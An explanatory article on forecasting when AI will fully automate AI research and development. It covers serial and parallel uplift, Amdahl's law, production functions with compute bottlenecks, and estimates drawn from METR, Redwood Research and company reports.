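# Forecasting when AI can fully automate AI research and development: feedback models, speed-up multipliers and research taste

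## What is being forecast, and how the speed-up is measured

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. Full automation means the work needs no people. Forecasters try to predict when AI companies will reach full automation, and how fast AI will improve before and after that. The timing and the speed are hard to separate because better models do more research, which leads to better models.

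According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* from the end of November 2026, AI agents at the companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The idea of such a loop dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Formal models came much later. An early one, in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, centred on computing power. Davidson split the work into tasks and estimated how much more computing power, counting gains from better algorithms, AI would need to go from doing a fifth of them to doing them all.

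Many people now call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they use the term for anything between a technology that helps to improve itself and full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on something narrower, self-sustaining acceleration. This means that AI progress keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution while human labour and physical computing power stay fixed, which full automation does not guarantee.

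### From a question to a new model

Suppose a team at an AI company suspects that its models learn too little from each page of text, and chooses to work on that problem over many others. A researcher designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models on the same text but changing one thing about the second, and an engineer codes it. The experiment runs on the company's chips for hours or weeks. The researcher then judges whether a small difference in the results is noise and whether it would persist in a model a thousand times larger. If the change holds up, the team uses it in the next main model. Training that model can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

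Choosing the problem, designing the experiment and interpreting the result all require research taste. Experimental taste is the narrower skill of designing and interpreting experiments on a problem that someone has already chosen. Coding and running the experiment are execution. According to AISI, AI has taken over much of the execution but rather little of the work that requires taste. Agents do propose some ideas, however, and they can't yet do all of the execution. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

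### Compute, and why progress gets harder

Every step after the choice of problem uses computing power, or compute. Companies use training compute to train the main model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including the AI workers that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90%. They found no public figures for what companies spend on running AI workers, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

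Research raises algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a company can match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Effective compute combines the hardware and the ideas:

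effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency are growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates for algorithmic efficiency vary more: one is threefold a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, and another is tenfold a year for the whole process. Effective compute, on which many forecasts rely, therefore grows 12- to 15-fold a year under the lower efficiency estimate and 40- to 50-fold under the higher one.

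The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Historically, many improvements have helped mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further ideas add nothing until the company gets more chips. If real AI development is even partly like this, a burst of automated research on fixed hardware would achieve less than the simple product suggests.

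Research also has diminishing returns, meaning that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented in 2020 that keeping up the same rate of progress took ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work, or be unable to divide the valuable part of it among themselves.

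In a hypothetical example, one doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 100 researcher-years and the next takes 150, so a staff of 100 needs 12 months for the first and 18 for the second. If AI makes the staff 1.5 times as productive before the second doubling begins, that doubling also takes 12 months, and the AI has only kept progress from slowing down. This is why Good overstated his case when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

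Experts disagree about how far the automation could go. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sets out where participants in a July 2025 workshop agreed and disagreed. Forecasting models differ partly on whether the speed-up compounds, with each gain in capability bringing the next one sooner, or only adds labour that soon runs short of compute and easy ideas. They also differ on whether human judgement about what to try limits the speed-up, or whether AI acquires that judgement too.

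### The milestones

Forecasts need an endpoint that people can recognise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose AI Futures Model simulates how automation progresses, uses several. It defines those for coding and research by what a company would choose to give up.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder (AC) as AI so capable that the leading AI company would give up all its human software engineers rather than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends this test to research as a whole. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. The last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all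 cognitive tasks.

AC and SAR compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass either milestone and keep its staff, because people and AI together might still do better than AI alone. Law or habit could also keep people in their jobs, which is why Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability" from automation. The last human researcher might therefore leave some time after SAR, though forecasters often treat the two dates as close.

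"AI writes most of the code" would be a poor milestone, and it is not on the list. Anthropic passed it some time ago. According to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Yet in August 2026 AI completed only 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with no more than high-level human supervision. That was up from 1% in March, so the gap may not last. Counting lines of code misses the hours people spend deciding what to ask for and checking the results, and it includes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. It also doesn't show whether the company would rather lose its engineers or its AI.

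### Five quantities, one name

"The multiplier" can mean several things. The table compares five quantities for an imaginary AI company.

| Quantity | What it measures | Imaginary company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | How much of the old workload AI now completes | 90% |
| Parallel uplift | How many times more workers, at normal speed and without AI, would be as useful as the AI | 10x |
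| Serial uplift | How many times faster the existing workers would have to go, without AI, to be as useful | 4x |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | How many times faster algorithmic efficiency improves than it would without AI | about 2.15x |
| Progress multiplier | How many times faster AI capabilities advance overall than they would without AI | about 1.75x |

Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90% of everyone's time at a company. People still do the other 10%, and they spend a further 15% of their old hours briefing the AI and checking its work. A week's work now takes a quarter of a week, so the serial uplift is 4. Getting the same result by hiring would take more than four times the staff, because a larger staff needs more coordination and some steps have to wait for others. If it would take ten times the staff, the parallel uplift is 10 for the same benefit.

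Those numbers are made up. The step from labour to progress uses constants from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research organisation that also supplies the thought experiments behind serial and parallel uplift. Its rule of thumb is

speed of algorithmic progress = (serial uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

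With experiment compute unchanged, a fourfold serial uplift speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which AI labour does not speed up in this calculation. The overall progress multiplier is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. It describes the pace at one moment, before diminishing returns set in.

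The constants are guesses, as Redwood Research acknowledges. It also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give progress multipliers of about 1.3 and 2.1. The two-thirds share for algorithms looks a little high. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold, algorithms account for only about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), and the same company's progress multiplier falls to about 1.5. Using the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth instead raises the share to around three-fifths.

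Even labour uplift alone can be ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that it depends on which tasks one counts. If a researcher spent 30 hours a week on experiments and 10 on drawing charts, and AI now makes charts ten times faster, last year's weekly work takes 31 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 1.3. But because charts are quicker to make, the researcher still spends 10 hours a week on them and produces ten times as many. That new week's work would take 130 hours without AI, an uplift of more than 3. METR (2026) uses an argument from the economics of price indices to show that the gain in value lies between the two figures, because most of the extra charts were not worth an hour each. Surveys that ask staff how much longer today's work would take without AI will therefore tend to overstate the gain in value.

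Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a fourfold "productivity uplift". Redwood Research complains that the company did not make clear what it meant by this, and the implied speed-up depends heavily on the definition. If it meant serial uplift, fourfold would imply progress about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood Research's own low-confidence guess for serial uplift was 1.55, which by the same formula speeds up progress by less than a fifth.

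The same confusion can also make a large effect look small. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's recent estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there 1.7-fold, and they warn that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Redwood Research's constants, a serial uplift of 1.7 would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold, and AI would have to provide a serial uplift of about 3.7 to speed it up 1.7-fold.

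## From automated tasks to faster research work

Suppose AI takes over tasks that used to fill half of a researcher's week and finishes them almost instantly. The researcher now needs about half a week for the same work, a speed-up of about 2. Making the AI faster at those tasks would barely help, because the remaining tasks still take half a week.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and forecasters now apply it to research. If AI does a share f of the work, measured by the hours people used to spend on it, Amdahl's law gives

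speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

The speed-up is 2 at f = 0.5, 10 at f = 0.9 and 100 at f = 0.99. Most of the gain comes as f approaches 1, where small errors in f change the speed-up a lot. A company that has automated 98% of its research works at half the speed of one that has automated 99%. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, METR builds on this formula and puts f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2.

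### When the automated part is slow

Amdahl's law in this form assumes that the automated tasks never delay the rest. The table shows how much the speed-up depends on this assumption. In the third column, AI does its tasks ten times as fast as people did, instead of instantly. In the last column, it does them instantly, but people spend 15% of their old hours briefing it and checking its work.

| Share automated (f) | AI's tasks take no time | AI is ten times as fast as people | AI's tasks take no time, but people brief and check |
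|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 | 6.3 |

At f = 0.9, the last column gives the fourfold serial uplift of the imaginary company described earlier. At f = 0.99, briefing and checking take up nearly all of the remaining time, so automating more tasks would barely increase the uplift.

METR defends the assumption by arguing that AI will either run much faster than people or run somewhat faster in many copies. Both require enough chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability from compute. A more capable AI can do more kinds of task, which raises the ceiling on the research speed-up, 1/(1 − f), but a company gets close to that ceiling only if it has the effective compute to run enough automated researchers.

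The ceiling disappears if f reaches 1. METR's simpler model assumes it never does, a deliberately cautious choice, so AI only approaches full automation. In its Q2 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lets its automation curve for coding pass 100%, because the group finds it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. In the median run of its model, AI speeds up coding about 32-fold by the time it reaches the Automated Coder milestone.

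### When tasks can partly replace each other

The law also assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. In real research, it partly can. A researcher who is unsure which of two training methods is better can think about it for a day, or can ask AI agents to code and test both, along with eight variants. If the coding is fast enough, the second option saves a day of thought.

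Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other. Kwa (2026), in a METR note on productivity at Anthropic, uses a standard formula for a researcher who divides time between coding and everything else:

serial uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

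β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and g is the factor by which AI multiplies the amount of coding done per hour. When σ = 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ = 1, it becomes g^β, which grows without limit as g increases. The table applies the formula to a job in which coding used to take half the time.

| σ | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Coding takes no time |
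|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |

Even weak substitution between tasks matters once AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Model uses a value equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/3 between coding tasks. At that value, automating 90% of the tasks allows a speed-up of up to 32 times, compared with 10 times if there were no substitution. Automating 99% allows up to 1,000 times, compared with 100.

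Estimates of σ are indirect and don't agree. One commentary on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, takes from it an elasticity of only 0.25 between AI-written code and human review, meaning that more code is a poor substitute for having people review it. Converted into Amdahl's terms, the study's results for autocomplete tools show a speed-up of 1.36 on the assisted tasks and 1.10 overall.

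Kwa gets a higher σ by working backwards from output. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. If coding used to take half their time and σ were 0, this couldn't have happened, because even engineers who no longer spent any time on coding could at most double their other work, and so would have a use for at most twice the code. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times faster, and engineers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or more.

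The resulting serial uplift hardly depends on σ. It is 2.75 at σ = 0.5, 2.83 at σ = 1 and 2.91 at σ = 2. If code is a poor replacement for other work, people would produce this much of it only if it took far less time than before, which frees many hours. If it is a good replacement, researchers will have moved more of their hours into coding, so the productivity of each hour need not have risen as much. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about eightfold, but they wouldn't at other values.

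All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Anthropic itself warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may need more lines for the same task. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per completed task, with wide uncertainty. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the extra code is also worth little, like the additional charts in the earlier example. Kwa's central guess is still a serial uplift of about 2.5, although others at METR disagree.

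Low-value code also weakens the case for a high σ. If people generate code because it is easy or fun, the line count rises just as it would if code were replacing other work. If three-quarters of the new lines were worthless, the amount of useful code would only have doubled, which is possible even if σ = 0. A σ well below 1 seems the safer assumption for research in which a person has to check each result.

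### Why more workers are worth less than faster ones

So far "speed-up" could mean either a serial or a parallel uplift. If AI does half of each researcher's tasks, each researcher finishes a project in half the time, which is a serial uplift. Suppose instead that AI replaces the half of the staff who wrote code, and the company moves them to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then has twice as many people working at the same speed as before, which is a parallel uplift of 2. METR's simpler model treats 1/(1 − f) as a parallel uplift and discounts it accordingly. Redwood Research likewise warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial uplift.

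Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates a tenfold serial uplift by imagining every researcher inside a time-warp bubble, living through ten days for each day outside. They think, read, talk and type ten times faster. Ten researchers at normal speed have as many working hours as one researcher in a bubble, but they get less done. They have to explain their work to each other and agree on who does what, and two of them may try the same idea without knowing it. Some steps also can't begin until others end. For example, nobody can choose the follow-up to an experiment before its result comes in, so the nine extra people may have to wait.

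(The bubble is generous in one respect. If the company's chips don't speed up too, a 12-hour overnight experiment seems to a researcher inside to take five days. Serial uplift counts the speed of labour only and leaves waiting for compute to a separate part of the calculation.)

Forecasters usually express the discount with an exponent:

serial equivalent = (parallel labour)^λ

They often set λ near 0.5, which means taking the square root of the increase in labour. Four times as many workers then double the speed, and a hundred times as many increase it tenfold. The imaginary company with a parallel uplift of 10 and a serial uplift of 4 has a slightly more favourable λ of 0.6. The choice of λ is mostly a judgement, and small changes to it have large effects when the increase in labour is large. A thousandfold increase gives a 32-fold serial uplift at λ = 0.5, but only 8-fold at 0.3 and 126-fold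 at 0.7.

### Turning uplift into headcount

The formula also works in reverse, so it can help check claims about uplift. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) applies it to a sevenfold serial uplift. With λ = 0.5, a company without AI would need 7² = 49 times as many people to match that uplift. One forty-ninth of the staff with AI would therefore be as productive as the whole staff without it, and the company would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that, and so doubts that their uplift is anywhere near seven.

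The opposite calculation starts from a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The remaining 60% would work at √0.6, or about 0.77, of the full team's speed. The trade breaks even if the newer AI provides a serial uplift of 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

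| λ | Staff needed to match a 7-fold serial uplift | Share of staff a company would give up for it | Serial uplift implied by giving up 40% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 660 times | 99.8% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 49 times | 98% | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 16 times | 94% | 1.43 |
| 1 | 7 times | 86% | 1.67 |

Tadepalli compares the 1.3 with the 7, but the two have different baselines. The OpenAI answer of 1.3 excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. If GPT-5.2 gave a serial uplift of 1.5 over having no AI, the total would be about 1.9, still far below 7.

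The 98% figure also assumes that λ stays at 0.5 as a company shrinks. A small team duplicates less work and needs fewer meetings, so losing each person probably slows its research more than the square root implies. Near the bottom of the table, where λ is 1, a sevenfold uplift would offset the loss of 86% of the staff. That figure is less surprising, but probably still higher than most researchers would accept.

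Counts of AI agents need the same conversion. OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run and doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. If an agent did as much in eight hours as a person does in a workday, which is a generous assumption, each researcher would have 4.1 workers' worth of labour, whose square root gives a serial uplift of about 2. If the agent did a tenth as much, the uplift would be less than 1.15.

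### Could the ability to divide work run short?

With a fixed λ, every doubling of the workforce raises research speed by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Cotra briefly doubts this, suggesting that Anthropic probably couldn't have matched a tenfold serial uplift however many people it hired. Trammell (2026) develops this doubt into a theory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

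Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, starts by observing that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is enough. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and assumes that the effective amount of research is set by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology.

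A robot factory illustrates the limit on how much adding people can speed up work. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, so more engineers could contribute, but somebody would have to invent it first. In AI research, the corresponding limits are the length of experiments, whose later computations have to wait for earlier ones, and the difficulty of finding a million different worthwhile things for a million researchers to do.

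Progress after full automation then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it falls behind that supply but still improves faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. That would explain why past data provide little evidence about the ceiling, and it also means that nobody knows how close the ceiling is.

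Unlike new human researchers, new copies of an AI agent can start with everything an earlier copy knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many agents can usefully work together, and cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, as an example of parallelization technology. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could make the copies more varied, so this may be temporary.

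A one-time improvement from agent teams need not change λ. If better coordination makes every agent twice as useful, the serial equivalent rises by a factor of 1.4 at λ = 0.5, and the next doubling of the number of agents still multiplies it by only 1.4. If λ itself rose to 0.7, each doubling would multiply it by 1.6. The two changes are easy to confuse because a ten-agent team would outperform a single agent in both cases.

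METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR regards these estimates as a soft upper limit on the true uplift. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the larger savings, but people who run many agents may also have work that is easy to split, and the available data can't separate these two explanations.

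Trammell proposes a better experiment, in which larger and larger groups of agents get the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and are compared on how far they get in a fixed time. The comparison would have to distinguish between the inefficiency of working in parallel and the increasing difficulty of the problem as the easy improvements run out. If each doubling of agents brought a smaller proportional gain than the last, λ would be falling and the groups would be nearing Trammell's ceiling. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools move the ceiling.

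### The hypothesis that AI only adds parallel coding labour

On a cautious reading, AI has so far provided only parallel coding uplift. On this hypothesis, AI is like a very large number of extra software engineers, but it doesn't make people any faster at choosing problems or interpreting results, so human judgement remains the slow step. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, gives this reading some support by describing the speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

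If the hypothesis is right, the number of agents and the amount of code they produce will grow much faster than the speed of research. For example, if half of a job used to be coding and AI has the effect of multiplying the number of engineers by 64, coding goes eight times as fast with λ = 0.5. The whole job goes 1.8 times as fast if coding can't replace other work (σ = 0), and 2.2 times as fast at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 times as many engineers, coding goes 100 times as fast, but the whole job goes only 2.0 times as fast at σ = 0 and 3.3 times as fast at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 it would go ten times as fast, so the hypothesis implies a modest effect only if σ is well below 1.

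It also predicts that, with σ below 1, researchers will spend less of the week on code and more on deciding what to try and interpreting the results. At σ = 0.5, an eightfold rise in useful code would cut coding from half of their time to 17%. Companies could check this against their own records.

A large enough serial uplift would refute the hypothesis. At σ = 0.5, coding alone can't produce more than a fourfold serial uplift in such a job. Even at σ = 1, a sevenfold uplift would require 49 times as much useful code and a tenfold uplift 100 times as much, whereas Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in raw lines for the second quarter of 2026. If careful measurement found a sevenfold uplift without an enormous rise in useful code, AI would have to be speeding up the rest of the job too. It may already be doing so slightly, and even a small speed-up would matter. On Kwa's figures at σ = 1,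 making the non-coding half 1.3 times faster raises the serial uplift from 2.8 to 3.2.

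## From faster research work to faster AI progress: the role of compute

A researcher who works ten times as fast has ten times as many ideas to test, but the same number of chips to test them on. Some ideas have to wait, and others get smaller experiments that reveal less. Forecasters model this with a research production function, a formula that gives the speed of algorithmic progress for any combination of labour and compute for experiments.

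### Cobb-Douglas and CES

The simpler of the two usual formulas is the Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of algorithmic progress = L^α × E^(1−α)

Redwood Research's rule of thumb is a Cobb-Douglas function of the serial uplift to labour (L) and the growth in experiment compute (E). The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters, and Redwood uses 0.55. If compute stays fixed, each doubling of labour makes progress only 1.46 times as fast, and a hundredfold uplift makes it about 13 times as fast. The function puts no upper limit on the speed-up as labour grows.

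The second formula adds the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between labour and compute. Economists call it the CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

speed of algorithmic progress = [α × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponents differ from those in Kwa's formula for coding because a researcher can move hours from coding to other work, but a company can't turn researchers into chips. At σ = 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, fixed compute caps the speed of progress, however much labour there is. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table uses α = 0.55 and holds experiment compute fixed.

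| σ | Labour 4 times faster | Labour 10 times faster | Labour 100 times faster | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 13 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 35 | no limit |

At a fourfold uplift, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 give similar results, so they are hard to distinguish using today's data. They give very different results for a company with a hundredfold uplift. Redwood Research thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas for increases of less than about 30-fold, and is less sure about larger increases.

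*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, calls a possible ceiling one of the strongest objections to the idea that better algorithms alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Yet Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model and surveys of AI researchers to estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up requires a 44-fold serial uplift if α = 0.55, and no uplift would be enough to produce it if σ = 0.5.

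### How much labour it takes to double progress

Cotra works backwards from overall progress to labour, starting from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, but suppose that AI labour caused all of it.

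If AI doesn't speed up the growth of training runs, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms previously accounted for two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they accounted for half, 3 times as fast. Cotra gives this range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

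Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so α = 0.5. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which gives a serial uplift of 4 to 9. (Squaring the narrower range would give 6.25 to 9.)

That would be enough when progress first doubles, but not for long. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, while the company keeps hiring at about the same rate as before. AI's uplift therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra suggests that the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months, although substantially more or less is plausible.

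A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose that before AI, a company had to double its combined input of labour and compute every year to keep progress steady. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, actual growth was close to this, with the supply of chips growing 3.3-fold a year and staff at leading companies two- to threefold. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, research input has to quadruple each year. Hiring and new chips still only double it, so AI has to supply the other doubling. Because research input grows only with the square root of labour, AI's uplift to labour must grow fourfold a year, from 4 at the start to 8 after six months. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift must rise from 6.25 to about 18 over the same period. Cotra's 10 is towards the lower end of this range.

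Redwood Research's formula, which forecasters often call Greenblatt's model after its developer, Ryan Greenblatt, provides a second calibration. It attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms, so algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a serial uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Because the formula ignores the depletion of easy ideas, this figure corresponds to Cotra's 4 to 9, not the 10.

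The table shows how the required serial uplift changes with α. The last column converts the uplift in the previous column into a parallel uplift, using λ = 0.5.

| Labour exponent (α) | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times | Parallel uplift needed for 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 | about 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 | 81 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 54 |
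| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 23 |

As α rises across Redwood Research's range, from 0.3 to 0.7, the uplift needed to double overall progress falls from 21 to 3.7. Redwood Research understands that the AI Futures Model would require an uplift of about 8, which corresponds to an α of 0.44 in this formula. In the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic estimated that the necessary uplift was roughly ten times what it had observed. That would be about 40 if the report's fourfold "productivity uplift" was serial, which would put α at only 0.25. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate.

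Kwa gets a lower figure, 3.5, using Redwood Research's exponents, but this is the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress alone. Kwa also points out that if experiment compute triples in a year and researchers get no faster, research input still rises about 1.6-fold. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the serial uplift reached 3.5, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI labour would contribute only a factor of 2.

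Company budgets offer a rough check on α. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics: a company that keeps its costs as low as possible divides its spending between inputs in proportion to how much a 1% increase in each would help. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Salaries buy more researchers rather than faster ones, and if λ = 0.5, a 1% larger staff helps only half as much as a 1% faster one. A company would then spend a third of its budget on salaries if α = 0.5. Without this adjustment, the salary share would imply an α of one-third, and doubling overall progress would take a 16-fold serial uplift. The budget data support Cotra's assumption only weakly, because the estimate is from 2024 and companies may be unable to hire as many good researchers as they would like at any salary.

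### Models that count workers instead of speed

Some models measure labour by the number of parallel workers instead of their speed, so the increases they require look far larger. At λ = 0.5, a ninefold increase in serial speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in the number of workers. The labour exponent in the production function is α for speed and α × λ for the number of workers. If α is also 0.5, these exponents are 0.5 and 0.25, and both 9^0.5 and 81^0.25 equal 3. A forecaster who says labour must rise ninefold may therefore agree completely with one who says it must rise 81-fold.

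The difference between serial and parallel uplift matters when forecasters convert a required uplift into a share of tasks automated, f. For a required serial uplift of 9, AI has to do 89% of the work if 1/(1 − f) is the serial uplift, but almost 99% if it is the parallel uplift, as in METR's simpler model.

The meaning of λ varies between models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies it to total research output rather than to labour alone. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average of historical estimates for three subfields of AI research, which implies that doubling research labour more than doubles progress. Compute grew quickly over the same period, and they warn that some of the apparent effect of research labour may have come from compute. Their λ can't replace the 0.5 in a formula that already counts compute separately.

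### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. σ measures how much more compute per employee a cost-minimising company buys when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee stays the same at σ = 0, doubles at σ = 1 and quadruples at σ = 2.

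They collected 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They then estimated σ with two versions of the production function.

The first version measures total research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

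The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Although compute became cheaper, the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies did not measurably replace these experiments with people. The estimated σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

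If the first version were right, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. That favours the second version, though it relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ, but any change in it over time would. Holding the fraction constant also assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed. By the estimate mentioned earlier, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, not a third as much.

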